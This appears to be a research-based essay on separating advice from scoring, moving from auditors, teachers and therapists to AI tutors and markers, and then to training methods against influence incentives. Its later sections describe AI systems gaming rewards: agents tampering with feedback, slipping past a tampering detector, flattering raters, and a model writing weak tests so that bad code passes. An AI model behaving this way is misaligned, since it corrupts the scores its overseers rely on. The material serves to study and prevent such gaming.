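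The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which of them mattered. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think they depended on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee and still invent the numbers. If factories can still choose their auditor, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even when someone checks. And a randomly assigned auditor still won't take samples if the fee doesn't cover the cost. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at these factories rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that it had some effect of its own. But the researchers introduced it for all of these auditors at once, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the rise.

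Auditors in the experiment kept recommending pollution controls under both systems, so scoring was not separated from advice, yet they became far more accurate. A few recommendations a year is much less involvement than a tutor's daily work with a student, but the result suggests that anyone separating the two roles should first look at who chooses and pays the scorer.

### Teachers who marked their own school's exams

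New York's high schools had a problem that did not come from money. For many years, teachers marked the Regents exams of students at their own school. The state sets these exams, which help decide whether students graduate. The main pass mark was 65 out of 100, and a lower one of 55 earned a lesser diploma that the state was phasing out. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied how these teachers marked papers near the pass marks.

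Dee and colleagues started from the fact that exam scores normally form a smooth curve. Suppose the curve implies that 100 students should have scored between 60 and 64, but only 56 did, while 44 more than expected scored 65 or slightly higher. The likely explanation is that teachers raised 44 of the scores. Applying this method to 1.6 million exams taken between 2004 and 2010, the researchers estimated that teachers had inflated 44% of the scores that would have fallen just below a pass mark, or about 6% of all scores. On history exams, students were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64 (Andrews, 2016, *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences*).

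Schools had to mark maths and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, but not if they had just passed, which gave teachers many chances to turn a fail into a pass. Inflation was somewhat more common in English and social studies, which rely more on essays. Exams for younger pupils in New York City, which the state marked centrally, also had high stakes and fixed pass marks, but their scores showed no such jumps.

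After newspapers exposed the practice in February 2011, the state banned second markings. The city then tried central marking, in which teachers from other schools graded the papers. In June 2012, 164 of the 330 high schools in the study took part, and by June 2013 every school did. The table shows the estimated share of scores just below 65 that teachers inflated.

| June exams | Schools in the 2012 trial | Other schools | How schools marked the exams |
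|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73% | 62% | Own teachers, with second markings |
| 2011 | 17% | 13% | Own teachers, no second markings |
| 2012 | 0.4% | 12% | Other schools' teachers, in trial schools only |
| 2013 | None detected | None detected | Other schools' teachers everywhere |

Score inflation fell by about 80% after second markings were banned, though the newspaper stories may have caused some of the fall. The evidence for central marking is stronger, because in 2012 both groups of schools were under the same ban and publicity, and inflation disappeared only where papers were marked centrally. Dee and colleagues caution that no school tried central marking while second markings were still allowed, so they can't say whether it would have been enough without the ban.

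The teachers seem to have inflated scores out of kindness. Inflation was more common before federal and city authorities began judging schools partly by these exams in the 2000s (60% of near-misses) than afterwards (42%). Money didn't explain the inflation either. In an experiment, teachers inflated 41% of near-misses where their schools could earn bonuses for better results and 44% where they couldn't. Inflation was also a habit of particular groups of teachers. Past inflation in a subject at a school predicted later inflation if the subject's teachers had stayed, but hardly did if they had all left.

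Among students who came close to passing, those with poor behaviour records were less likely to get the extra marks. An inflated pass raised a student's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking the courses and exams for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, probably because some students moved on without learning the basics. After the reforms, more students near the pass mark failed and retook the exam. The share of these students who scored at least 70 within two years rose by nearly 10 percentage points.

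Western Governors University, an online university in the United States, builds the same separation into its staffing. Course instructors teach and help students, while other staff, called evaluators, mark the students' work against a published rubric. This shows that a large university can divide the jobs permanently, although the arrangement alone doesn't show how much more accurate the marks are.

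### Therapists as court experts

In clinical practice, the strongest case for using different people concerns therapists and courts. Suppose a woman seeks compensation for depression after a car crash, and the court needs to know whether the crash caused it. *On Wearing Two Hats* (Strasburger, Gutheil and Brodsky, 1997) and *Irreconcilable Conflict Between Therapeutic and Forensic Roles* (Greenberg and Shuman, 1997) argue that her therapist should refuse to give an opinion on this, despite knowing her well.

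A therapist tries to understand events as the patient experienced them and rarely has to check the patient's story against records or other people's accounts, but a court expert must. The therapist is also on the patient's side and wants the treatment to succeed, which makes it hard to be neutral. Combining the roles can also damage the treatment. A patient who expects her therapist to testify has a reason to exaggerate her symptoms and hide that she was depressed before the crash, which may lead the therapist to treat the wrong problem.

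The ethics guidelines of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law therefore advise psychiatrists to generally avoid acting as expert witnesses for their own patients. A therapist can still tell the court what they observed, which diagnosis they made and what treatment they gave. A separate expert then examines the patient and gives an opinion on what caused the condition. This expert may spend only a few hours with someone the therapist has known for years, but the therapist's factual testimony partly makes up for this. The case for the rule rests mostly on clinical reasoning and experience, and much less on measurements of whether courts reach better decisions.

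An expert who has no part in treatment can still have a conflict of interest. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid more than 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from their files. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who believed they were working for the defence. None of them had treated the offenders, so barring therapists from acting as assessors would not have prevented this bias.

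### Coaching and appraisal at General Electric

Most managers both coach their staff and rate them for pay and promotion. *Split Roles in Performance Appraisal* (Meyer, Kay and French, 1965) studied how this worked for 92 employees at General Electric. Managers first reviewed each person's performance and salary, then held another meeting to set goals. Before the reviews, only 2 of the 92 had rated their own performance below average, so most heard a less favourable judgement than they expected. Employees became more defensive the more their managers criticised them, and they later improved least in the areas criticised most. Managers estimated that employees had achieved about 65% of the improvements that were made into specific goals, compared with 27% of those that were only mentioned.

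The researchers concluded that managers shouldn't discuss salary and improvement in the same interview. This became standard advice, but the study hadn't compared separate and combined interviews while keeping everything else the same. Managers may also criticise people most for the faults that are hardest to fix.

Later research only partly supported the advice. Prince and Lawler (1986), in *Does Salary Discussion Hurt the Developmental Performance Appraisal?*, found that talking about pay did little harm to employees' views of an appraisal and sometimes improved them. There is better evidence that combining the purposes distorts ratings. Jawahar and Williams (1997), in *Where All the Children Are Above Average*, pooled 22 studies and found that ratings were about a third of a standard deviation higher when they would affect decisions such as pay than when they were only for research or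 development.

Splitting the interview is also the weakest separation described here, because the same manager conducts both halves. If an employee admits in a coaching session that she struggles with budgets, she can't expect her boss to forget it by the pay review.

### What carries over to AI

An AI marker has no career to protect and no favourite students, so some of the reasons people give lenient scores don't apply to it, but they still apply to the people who run it. If a company sells a school both a tutor and a marker, high grades make the tutor look effective, and the company controls how strict the marker is. The school may also want high grades, because parents and officials judge it by them. As in the Gujarat experiment, an independent body should choose and pay the assessor. Here, that means an exam board or regulator should choose and pay for the marker, at a price that covers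 accurate marking.

A training objective can affect software much as fees affect auditors. If training rewards a system for high grades, paying the company from a central fund wouldn't stop the system from marking generously.

An AI tutor and an AI marker may have different names but run on the same underlying model. If that model wrongly treats a p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true, the tutor may teach the error and the marker may then accept it. This is a more severe form of the auditor's problem of reviewing one's own work, because even two accountants at the same firm have different minds. If the tutor and marker also share a memory, holding the lesson and the exam in separate sessions achieves little more than General Electric's separate interviews did.

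It is easier to withhold information from software than from a teacher who knows the student. Developers can give an AI marker the exam answer without the student's name, her conversations with the tutor or her predicted grade, and can use methods from computer security to enforce these limits. A teacher who has read the tutor's notes can't then mark the answer as if they hadn't, but developers can have the AI mark it with and without the notes to see whether the notes change the grade.

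The marker will sometimes need information that only the tutor has. Like a therapist testifying in court, the tutor could report a fact, such as that the student wrote an assignment without hints, but not recommend a grade. As the British audit firms found, someone would have to decide in advance what kinds of help may pass between the two.

Back-checks carry over to AI less completely. In Gujarat they also put pressure on auditors, who knew they could lose money or future work. Checking a deployed AI marker won't make it more accurate unless its developers use the results to correct or replace it. The checker also has to be different enough from the marker to detect its mistakes. This matters more than it did in Gujarat, because a single AI marker can make the same mistake with every student in the country, while dozens of firms carried out the Gujarat audits and a bad firm affected only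 its own clients.

Separating the roles doesn't remove the dilemma that New York's teachers faced. Some students who narrowly fail will leave school without a diploma, and accurate marking won't help them. A school that wants to give them another chance can offer extra teaching and an early retake without changing their scores.

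## Deciding when the two roles must be separated

Outside scoring was worth the effort in Gujarat's factories and New York's high schools because officials used the results to decide which factories to punish and which students could graduate. A school would gain much less from bringing in an outside examiner for every practice question a tutor set. Anyone who buys or builds a system that does both jobs must therefore decide which of its scores need protection, and how much.

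### Five questions about each score

The procedure here is a synthesis of the research and professional practice described so far. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It asks five questions about each score, because one system can produce several scores that need different treatment:

1. Does anyone use the score for more than guiding help?
2. Can the adviser move the scored outcome?
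3. Does anyone reward the system, or the company behind it, for the score's accuracy or direction?
4. Does anyone independent check the outcome?
5. Can the person refuse?

If a tutor uses an estimate that a student is weak at algebra only to choose her next exercises, the estimate guides help. It has further consequences if her school uses it to put her in a lower class. Organisations often find new uses for data they already hold, so asking who can see a score is safer than asking what its designers meant it for.

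The adviser can change the outcome if it has real performative power over the people scored, and measuring that power usually takes a randomised trial. Advice that raises a student's mark without teaching her anything also counts as changing the outcome, because a university will see only the mark.

Rewards include training losses, fees, sales and the figures managers use to choose between versions of the system. A reward for accuracy can encourage the system to steer the people it scores. A reward for direction means that someone gains from high scores or from low ones. For example, a company that sells an AI tutor gains from good grades.

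An independent check must be done by someone who gains nothing from the score, and it must include people who scored badly. A bank that lends only to applicants with high scores never learns which low scorers would have repaid. Even a complete repayment record wouldn't show which defaults the bank's own interest rates had caused.

People are free to refuse the advice or the score only if they can turn it down and still get the course, job or loan on fair terms. A student whose school has bought one AI tutor for everyone doesn't have that choice.

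Often nobody will know the answer to one of these questions. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) discuss systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person, such as tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful, whereas until now critics have had to show that it is. On that principle, a missing answer should be treated as an unfavourable one. They base their conclusion on eight consequential examples, chosen from 387 reports, articles and web pages. In every example, they found at least partial evidence for all seven of their criticisms.

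### Four degrees of separation

The lightest arrangement is only to record influence. One system keeps both roles, but it logs each score, who saw it and what help followed. Storage is cheap, and an evaluator can use the log to investigate later. The main drawback is the risk to privacy, since the log holds a detailed history of each student's mistakes and somebody has to protect it. Recording also prevents nothing by itself, so if the tutor is discouraging weak students, the log will only help someone find out afterwards.

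Giving the two roles separate objectives means judging each by a measure that the other cannot improve, though they may still share a model. A school might judge the tutoring by an outside test and the forecasts on students who never saw their forecasts. The school then has to pay for the test, and some students miss a forecast that might have helped them. Development also slows, because outside results may arrive once a year while the tutor's own scores arrive every day. If the roles share a model, the same error about statistics can still affect both.

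A firewall requires separate components as well as separate objectives. The marker receives the exam answer but not the tutoring history, and the tutor has no access to information about how the marker awards credit. The company must build and test two components and decide which facts may pass between them. The marker also loses useful context, such as evidence from tutoring that a student's elegant essay follows a template. Since one company still runs both components, a manager who wants better results can tell the marker's developers to make it more lenient.

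Putting the two roles in separate organisations removes that manager's authority over the marker, provided that whoever chooses and pays the scorer doesn't gain from the scores either. This is the most expensive degree of separation. It requires a second contract, results arrive more slowly, and the tutor may learn only a student's grade and not which questions she got wrong. It also doesn't guarantee independent judgement, because two companies can build their products on the same language model.

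The answers to the five questions show which degree of separation to choose. If a score only guides help, recording influence is normally enough. Separate objectives become necessary when the adviser can change the outcome and someone also rewards the system for the score. A tutor that makes its forecasts more accurate by discouraging its weaker class does harm even if no university sees the forecasts. Recording is also enough when people use the score to make a decision but there is good evidence that the adviser can't change the outcome.

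That leaves the scores that have consequences and that the adviser can influence. For these, the degree of separation needed depends on how many of three problems apply: someone rewards the system for the score, nobody independent checks the outcome, and the person can't refuse. With one problem or none, separate objectives are enough. Two problems require a firewall, and three require separate organisations. Giving the problems equal weight is a simplification, and a very serious consequence, such as prison, would justify the next degree of separation.

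### The case for keeping the roles together

Medicine is the best example of combining the two roles. A doctor diagnoses an infection, prescribes an antibiotic and uses the patient's recovery to check the diagnosis. Because the treatment is part of the assessment, requiring one doctor to diagnose and another to treat would delay care and waste what the first doctor had learned.

Good teaching works the same way. When a student gets a problem wrong, an AI tutor may not know whether she misread the question or confuses a sample with a population. It can give her a hint about samples and see whether she then solves the problem.

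These are good reasons to let a tutor assess its students all year, but they apply to assessment that guides help. A patient gains nothing from a flattering diagnosis, and if the diagnosis is wrong, the doctor will often find out when the treatment fails. When the diagnosis decides whether the patient gets sick pay, she can gain from a wrong one, and the error may never come to light. She and her doctor then face the same pressures as a patient and the therapist who testifies for her. A student's situation changes in the same way when she goes from asking her tutor for a hint to sitting the exam that decides her university place.

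#### One predictor for both aims

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) gives a mathematical argument for joining the two roles. For example, a school may want accurate forecasts and also want its students to pass. Developers who train a model with a single loss function must choose between these aims before training. Kim and Perdomo prove that one predictor can serve both, by estimating each student's chance of passing under each decision the school could make. The school can then work out the best decision for whichever aim it prefers, without training a new model.

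The predictor has to learn which exercises suit which students, as an example adapted from Kim and Perdomo shows. Suppose that half the students learn best from worked examples and half from open problems. Students pass 70% of the time with exercises that suit them and 30% of the time with the other kind. If the school assigns exercises at random, the pass rate is 50% for each type of student and each type of exercise. A simple model that adds an effect for the student to an effect for the exercise will therefore predict 50% for everyone, which can't help the school choose exercises. Kim and Perdomo's method looks for decision rules under which the model's predicted losses differ from the real ones, corrects the model, and repeats until the remaining differences are small.

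Once the predictor can show which exercises suit which students, a school that wants more students to pass will assign the suitable ones. A school that wants only accurate forecasts has no reason to do this, because forecasts can be equally accurate whether most students pass or fail. Forecasting 70% for a group in which 70% pass gives an average squared error of 0.21, and so does forecasting 30% for a group in which 30% pass. The same predictor can serve both aims, but someone still has to choose between them.

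The theorem also assumes that the decision may change the student's result but not the information the predictor uses about her, so it does not cover gaming. It requires two possible outcomes and a limited number of decisions, and the developers must list in advance the aims the predictor will serve. Kim and Perdomo's learning method also needs data from a trial that assigned decisions at random. Their guarantee can still hold when the mix of students changes, but only if the change has an outside cause and the developers allowed for it during training.

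More importantly, the theorem assumes that somebody observes whether the student passed. If the tutor marks the exam, it supplies that observation itself, and its predictions could match its own lenient marking perfectly. Kim and Perdomo therefore give good support for using one model to forecast results and choose help, but not for letting that model decide who has passed.

Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, also recommend predicting what would happen under each option, but they object to using predictions to steer. Their first concern is that an ordinary risk score is ambiguous. "High risk of long-term unemployment" may mean that a worker will stay unemployed unless someone helps, or that she will stay unemployed whatever anyone does, so the same score could lead one caseworker to hurry to help her and another to give up on her.

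A model trained on pneumonia patients shows how dangerous this ambiguity can be. It predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the score to decide whom to admit, they would have sent home patients who needed that care to survive. Estimating the risk separately with and without admission would have avoided this mistake.

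Zezulka and Genin also worry about trust. In a case they invented, modellers want to get more unemployed women into training. The modellers know that caseworkers in Graz reserve places for people at moderate risk, so they label more women as moderate. The caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted, suspect that the real risks are higher, and start to reserve places for people with low scores, who are more often men. The relabelling ends up hurting the women it was meant to help. This is a reason to give a scorer its own objective of honest reporting, even when it exists only to inform an adviser.

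#### Judging the whole system by its results

Another argument against separation is that accuracy is the wrong test for a system meant to help. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that organisations should treat a predictive system as an intervention from the start and compare it with what they would have done without it. Hullman, a co-author, writes in *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* that introducing such a system is a policy change, so people should evaluate it as one.

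No measure of accuracy could have shown in advance which of the following systems would help people. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomised trial found that advising students with the help of data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warnings found weak effects or none. These two results aren't directly comparable, because one concerns a university and the other concerns schools. In another trial, caseworkers who received a tool that recommended the most effective programme for each jobseeker largely ignored it.

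Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, go further and show that the best measurement for predicting an outcome is almost never the best for improving it. They quote an education researcher's comment from an earlier study: "You don't improve things by predicting them better." A simple version of their model fits the tutor well.

Suppose a student passes only if she knows enough algebra and has enough time to study. A quarter of students lack the algebra and a quarter lack the time, independently. Out of 160 students, 90 have both and pass, 30 lack only algebra, 30 lack only time, and 10 lack both. The school can give each student either algebra lessons or money that lets her work fewer hours. Either one costs half as much as a pass is worth.

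A perfect forecast identifies the 70 students who will fail but not what they need. Algebra lessons for all 70 would cost as much as 35 passes are worth and produce only 30, so the school would do better to ignore the forecast. An algebra test identifies the 40 who don't know algebra. Teaching only them would cost as much as 20 passes are worth and also produce 30, a net gain of 10. Yet the test predicts failure less accurately than the forecast, because it misses the 30 students who know algebra but will fail for lack of time.

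The exception is when one kind of help works for everybody, so the school only needs to know who will fail. Liu, Barocas and colleagues prove that a forecast of the outcome is the best single measurement for choosing help only in that case. Such a forecast usually isn't part of the best set of measurements either. Wang and colleagues reached a similar view from practice, finding no real problem in which a prediction alone was enough to identify the best intervention.

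Both groups are right about systems that exist to help, and a school that bought a tutor for its forecasting accuracy would be making the mistake they describe. But a university reads a student's statistics grade to learn whether she understands statistics, not whether the marking did her good. If scores were judged only by whether they helped students, the unearned passes that New York's teachers gave would look like a success, because they raised those students' chances of graduating.

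The measurement result also gives a positive reason to separate the two kinds of assessment. If the test that best guides help differs from the one that best describes the final outcome, a school loses little by running both. The tutor can keep its diagnostic tests, and someone else can set and mark the exam.

### What the law already settles

No general law in Europe or the United States prohibits a system that teaches or advises a person from also scoring them, but several laws restrict how a company can combine the two roles.

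The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, comes closest to requiring a firewall. Under its purpose-limitation rule, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. A company that collected practice answers to teach people would need a strong justification for using those answers to grade them. But if the company has a lawful reason for both uses and announces both at the start, purpose limitation alone may not stop it.

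Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly agreed to it. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human review.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA's credit scores. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A company that scores job applicants therefore can't assume it is exempt because an employer makes the final decision. The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone relying on one of its exceptions should check the current wording.

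The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) bans some uses of AI, and the original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One of them, reproduced in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. A tutor that came to discourage weak students because its developers kept the most accurate version would probably fall outside this ban, since nobody made it manipulative on purpose. The ban therefore covers deliberate manipulation much better than steering.

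The AI Act also prohibits some social scoring, in which an organisation rates people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics. *EU AI Act prohibited practices* explains that the ban applies when the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. An insurer that charged a student more because her tutor had rated her as lazy could fall under it. The Act also bans employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission reads this ban as covering signals such as faces and voices, so a system that looks only at the content of a written message would fall outside it.

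Besides its bans, the AI Act has a list of high-risk uses, which it allows under strict conditions, including human oversight and record-keeping. The list includes recruitment and education. The European Commission says education is included because these systems may determine the course of a person's education and career. Statewatch's *Annex I* shows that the list covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". A tutor that evaluates students only to choose their next exercise can therefore count as high-risk, so the AI Act is stricter than the procedure above about scores that only guide help. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (May 2026) devote a section to this category.

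The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The Act doesn't require a separate scorer, and this rule is the closest it comes to regulating performativity.

The National Law Review reports that the EU postponed the conditions for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for education, employment and the other stand-alone uses on the list. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), still exempts systems already on the market by the new date unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A private college that buys an AI tutor in 2027 and never changes it much could therefore use it for years without these protections.

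In New York City, under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop or sell the tool, or have a financial interest in the company behind it. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it, but doesn't have to offer them another way to apply.

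New York's audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity. It doesn't test whether people with high scores do the job better, or whether the company that scored them also coached them. So New York requires the auditor to be independent of the scorer but still lets the scorer advise the people it scores.

### The procedure applied to four systems

The table applies the five questions to the systems described at the beginning. The tutor appears twice because its running forecast and its final grade need different treatment. The answers are for typical products and could change depending on a company's contracts or training methods.

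| Score | Used beyond guiding help? | Can the adviser move it? | Reward for the score? | Independent check? | Can the person refuse? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor's running forecast | No | Yes | Yes, if developers keep the most accurate version | Yes, if someone else marks the exam | No | Separate objectives |
| Tutor's final grade | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Separate organisations |
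| Hiring system's ranking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for people hired | Coaching, but rarely the score | Separate components with a firewall |
| Insurer's driving score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from crash claims | Yes, by choosing another insurer | Separate objectives |
| Chatbot's distress estimate | No, if it only guides support | Yes | No, if the company judges the quality of replies | Very little | Partly | Recording influence only |

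The tutor can keep using its forecast to choose exercises. Its developers should judge the teaching by results that the tutor didn't mark. They should not choose between versions of the tutor by how accurate the forecasts were among students who saw those forecasts. The final grade has all three problems, so the marker should come from another organisation, and neither the school nor the tutoring company should choose the marker.

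A score can move from one row to the other when its use changes. British universities make many of their offers on predicted grades. If the school sent them the tutor's forecast, the forecast would have consequences, someone would still be rewarding it, and the student still couldn't refuse. The later exam would independently check the forecast, so the forecast would have two problems and need a firewall.

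A job site that coaches candidates and ranks them for employers has a weak check on its ranking, because employers see how well the people they hire perform but learn nothing about the people the score kept out. A firewall should therefore keep coaching sessions and early résumé drafts from the scorer, and the details of the scoring rule from the coach. An employer can improve the check by interviewing a random sample of low-scoring applicants without telling the interviewers their scores. If it did this long enough to learn whether the ranking was right, separate objectives might be enough without the firewall.

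The two roles should be separated more strictly, with another organisation doing the scoring, if candidates couldn't realistically decline the coaching. This would be the case if, for example, an employer accepted applications only through the site and candidates who wrote their own résumés almost never got an interview.

The driving score needs less separation because crashes happen whether or not the insurer's formula predicts them, and other drivers, repairers and the police often have their own records. With separate objectives, the people who write the formula would be judged on how well it predicts crashes, not on how far scores rise or how many drivers use the company's other products. Tesla's flat score of 100 for miles driven on its own driver-assistance system doesn't meet that standard, but a score estimated from the crash record for those miles would.

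Crash records would also show whether a high insurance score makes drivers take more risks, an effect that a rise in scores could hide. Wang and colleagues imagine a state that licenses teenagers to drive if a model predicts they will be safe. The teenagers who pass start to believe they are safe drivers, take more risks and cancel out the early gains. European law gives drivers less protection here than it gives students, because the AI Act's high-risk list covers life and health insurance but not car insurance. The verdict also depends on competition, because if every insurer required tracking, drivers could no longer refuse it and the score would need a firewall.

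The case for joining the two roles is strongest for the chatbot. When a user describes a plan for suicide, the system has to estimate the danger and respond within the same conversation, because the user could die while waiting for a separate assessor. The company should record what the system estimated, how it replied and whether it alerted anyone. If the company rewards the model for a fall in detected distress, the chatbot needs separate objectives for assessment and intervention, because users can produce that fall just by keeping quiet.

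Alerting a contact the user chose is a more serious step, but it is still a form of help. Passing the estimate to an employer or a life insurer would be different, because it would then affect the user's job or premiums, nobody could easily check it, and people in distress would have a strong reason to hide it from the chatbot. A firewall inside the company would be the minimum, and not sharing the estimate at all would be better.

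## Training a scorer that does not profit from influence

Giving the tutor's forecast its own objective achieves little if the tutor can still do better on that objective by influencing students. Squared error on the June results has this problem, because the tutor can lower it by telling everyone in the weaker class that they will fail. Researchers have proposed several ways to train a system so that such influence doesn't improve its score. Most of these ideas date from 2017 to 2022, when researchers tested them on small networks and simulated people. Tests on language models have followed since 2025.

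### Which arrow to cut

A causal influence diagram uses arrows to show how a system's choices affect the world and, in the end, the system's reward. If developers reward the tutor for accurate forecasts, the diagram contains four chains:

- Forecast → reward. A forecast closer to the result earns more, which is what the developers want.
- Forecast → student → result → reward. The student hears the forecast, works more or less, and gets a result closer to it.
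- Lessons → student → result → reward. Teaching can also make her result easier to predict.
- Tutor → recorded result → reward. A tutor that marks the exam, or can sway whoever does, can change the record without changing the student.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses such diagrams to locate bad incentives. A system can have an incentive to control the student only if a chain of arrows runs from its choices, through her, to its reward. Developers can therefore remove the incentive by breaking the chain at any point, while leaving the tutor's real influence on her in place.

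### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that earns reward only for answers that nobody sees. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether to hide it. If it stays hidden, an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. If people get to read it, the reward is zero. In symbols,

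R = I_E × S(F, o)

where o is the forecast, F is the outcome, S is a proper scoring rule, and I_E is 1 for a hidden forecast and 0 otherwise. A hidden forecast can't reach the student, so this cuts the arrow from forecast to student in every case that counts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two copies of the world, with the reward attached only to the copy where nobody reads the answer.

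In the tutor example, the hidden cases are a holdout of students who hear no forecast. If 55% of the stronger class would pass without hearing one, a forecast of 0.55 has an average loss of about 0.25 among holdout students and a forecast of 1.0 has a loss of 0.45, so the tutor can no longer lower its loss by announcing certain success. But when the tutor announces 0.55 to everyone else, 57.5% of them pass, so the forecast that is accurate for the holdout is slightly too low for the students who hear it.

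Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same gap when they trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 10 got a forecast of 10, then earned 13 because the forecast was published.

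A hospital may prefer a forecast with this gap, since it needs to know the risk a patient would face without extra care. But holdout patients must go without whatever help the forecast would have prompted.

The method is also slow, because the system learns nothing from published forecasts. A school with 2,000 students and a 5% holdout gets 100 useful results a year. An independent source must record those results, or the tutor could still gain by changing the record. The school must also stop other software from giving holdout students a forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly warn against putting a hidden question to a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

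Hiding forecasts doesn't stop the tutor from influencing students through its lessons. If the reward for accurate forecasts also trains the part of the tutor that chooses exercises, that part can still get more reward by choosing exercises that make students more predictable. Developers should use the holdout results to train only the forecasts, and train the teaching on something else.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides the answer only in the world model the system uses for planning. No student has to go without a forecast, but the quality of the result depends on how accurately the model predicts students' behavior without one.

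Developers could apply the original method to a language model with existing training methods. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports using reinforcement learning to train the language model GPT-OSS-120b on forecasts, with five proper scoring rules as rewards. Training on squared error gave the best squared error, and training on a logarithmic score gave the best calibration. A school's developers could use the same procedure on holdout results alone. But Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) warns that a model trained only on events it couldn't affect may generalise in a way that exploits its influence once it has some.

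### Rating an action the tutor did not take

Developers often train on people's ratings because no exam result is available, but a system trained this way can learn to influence the ratings. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a remedy in which the system draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating.

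Suppose the tutor can either explain a mistake or flatter the teacher. She would honestly rate the explanation 6 and the flattery 4, but flattery puts her in such a good mood that she adds 5 to whatever she rates next. With ordinary ratings, explaining earns 6 and flattery earns 9, so the tutor learns to flatter. With decoupled ratings, and a tutor that flatters half the time, the bonus adds an average of 2.5 to both ratings. Explaining then earns 8.5 and flattery 6.5, which keeps the honest difference of 2. The tutor can still affect the teacher's mood, but the action being rated no longer influences its own rating.

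The researchers tested this in a 3D game in which a simulated agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. The table gives results for the game's main task.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
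| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from approval itself, which is based on each action's long-term merits and so gives the agent no reason to set up later chances to tamper. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. The approval came from a network that had already learned the game with secure rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how well human supervisors would do.

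The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. Filtering the behaviour of language models has had similar problems. When Williams and colleagues mixed safety data into training on simulated user feedback, the models remained nearly as harmful but did better on safety tests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that safety training can reduce or increase the harm, depending on how researchers design the environment.

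Decoupled approval's guarantee assumes that tampering shifts all ratings equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong an assumption for many real settings. If the tutor's flattery convinces the teacher that flattery is good teaching, only the ratings of flattery rise by 5. Flattery then earns 4, plus 5 times the share of occasions on which the tutor uses it, and it beats explaining once that share passes 40%. The method is safer if the tutor rarely flatters to begin with. It also requires teachers to judge hints that no student received, which is harder than judging what happened.

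### Approving each step in advance

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the main test of these ideas on language models. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Training counts only the reward for the current step, but that reward includes an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The results that actually follow don't affect the reward. For example, a teacher would approve a lesson because it seems likely to help, and the student's eventual grade would play no part in training.

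In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, as a tutor might help set the exam it prepares students for. It earned reward for writing correct tests and for writing a program that passed them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad programs passed. Under MONA, it earned less reward in training but wrote better programs, as judged by tests it hadn't written.

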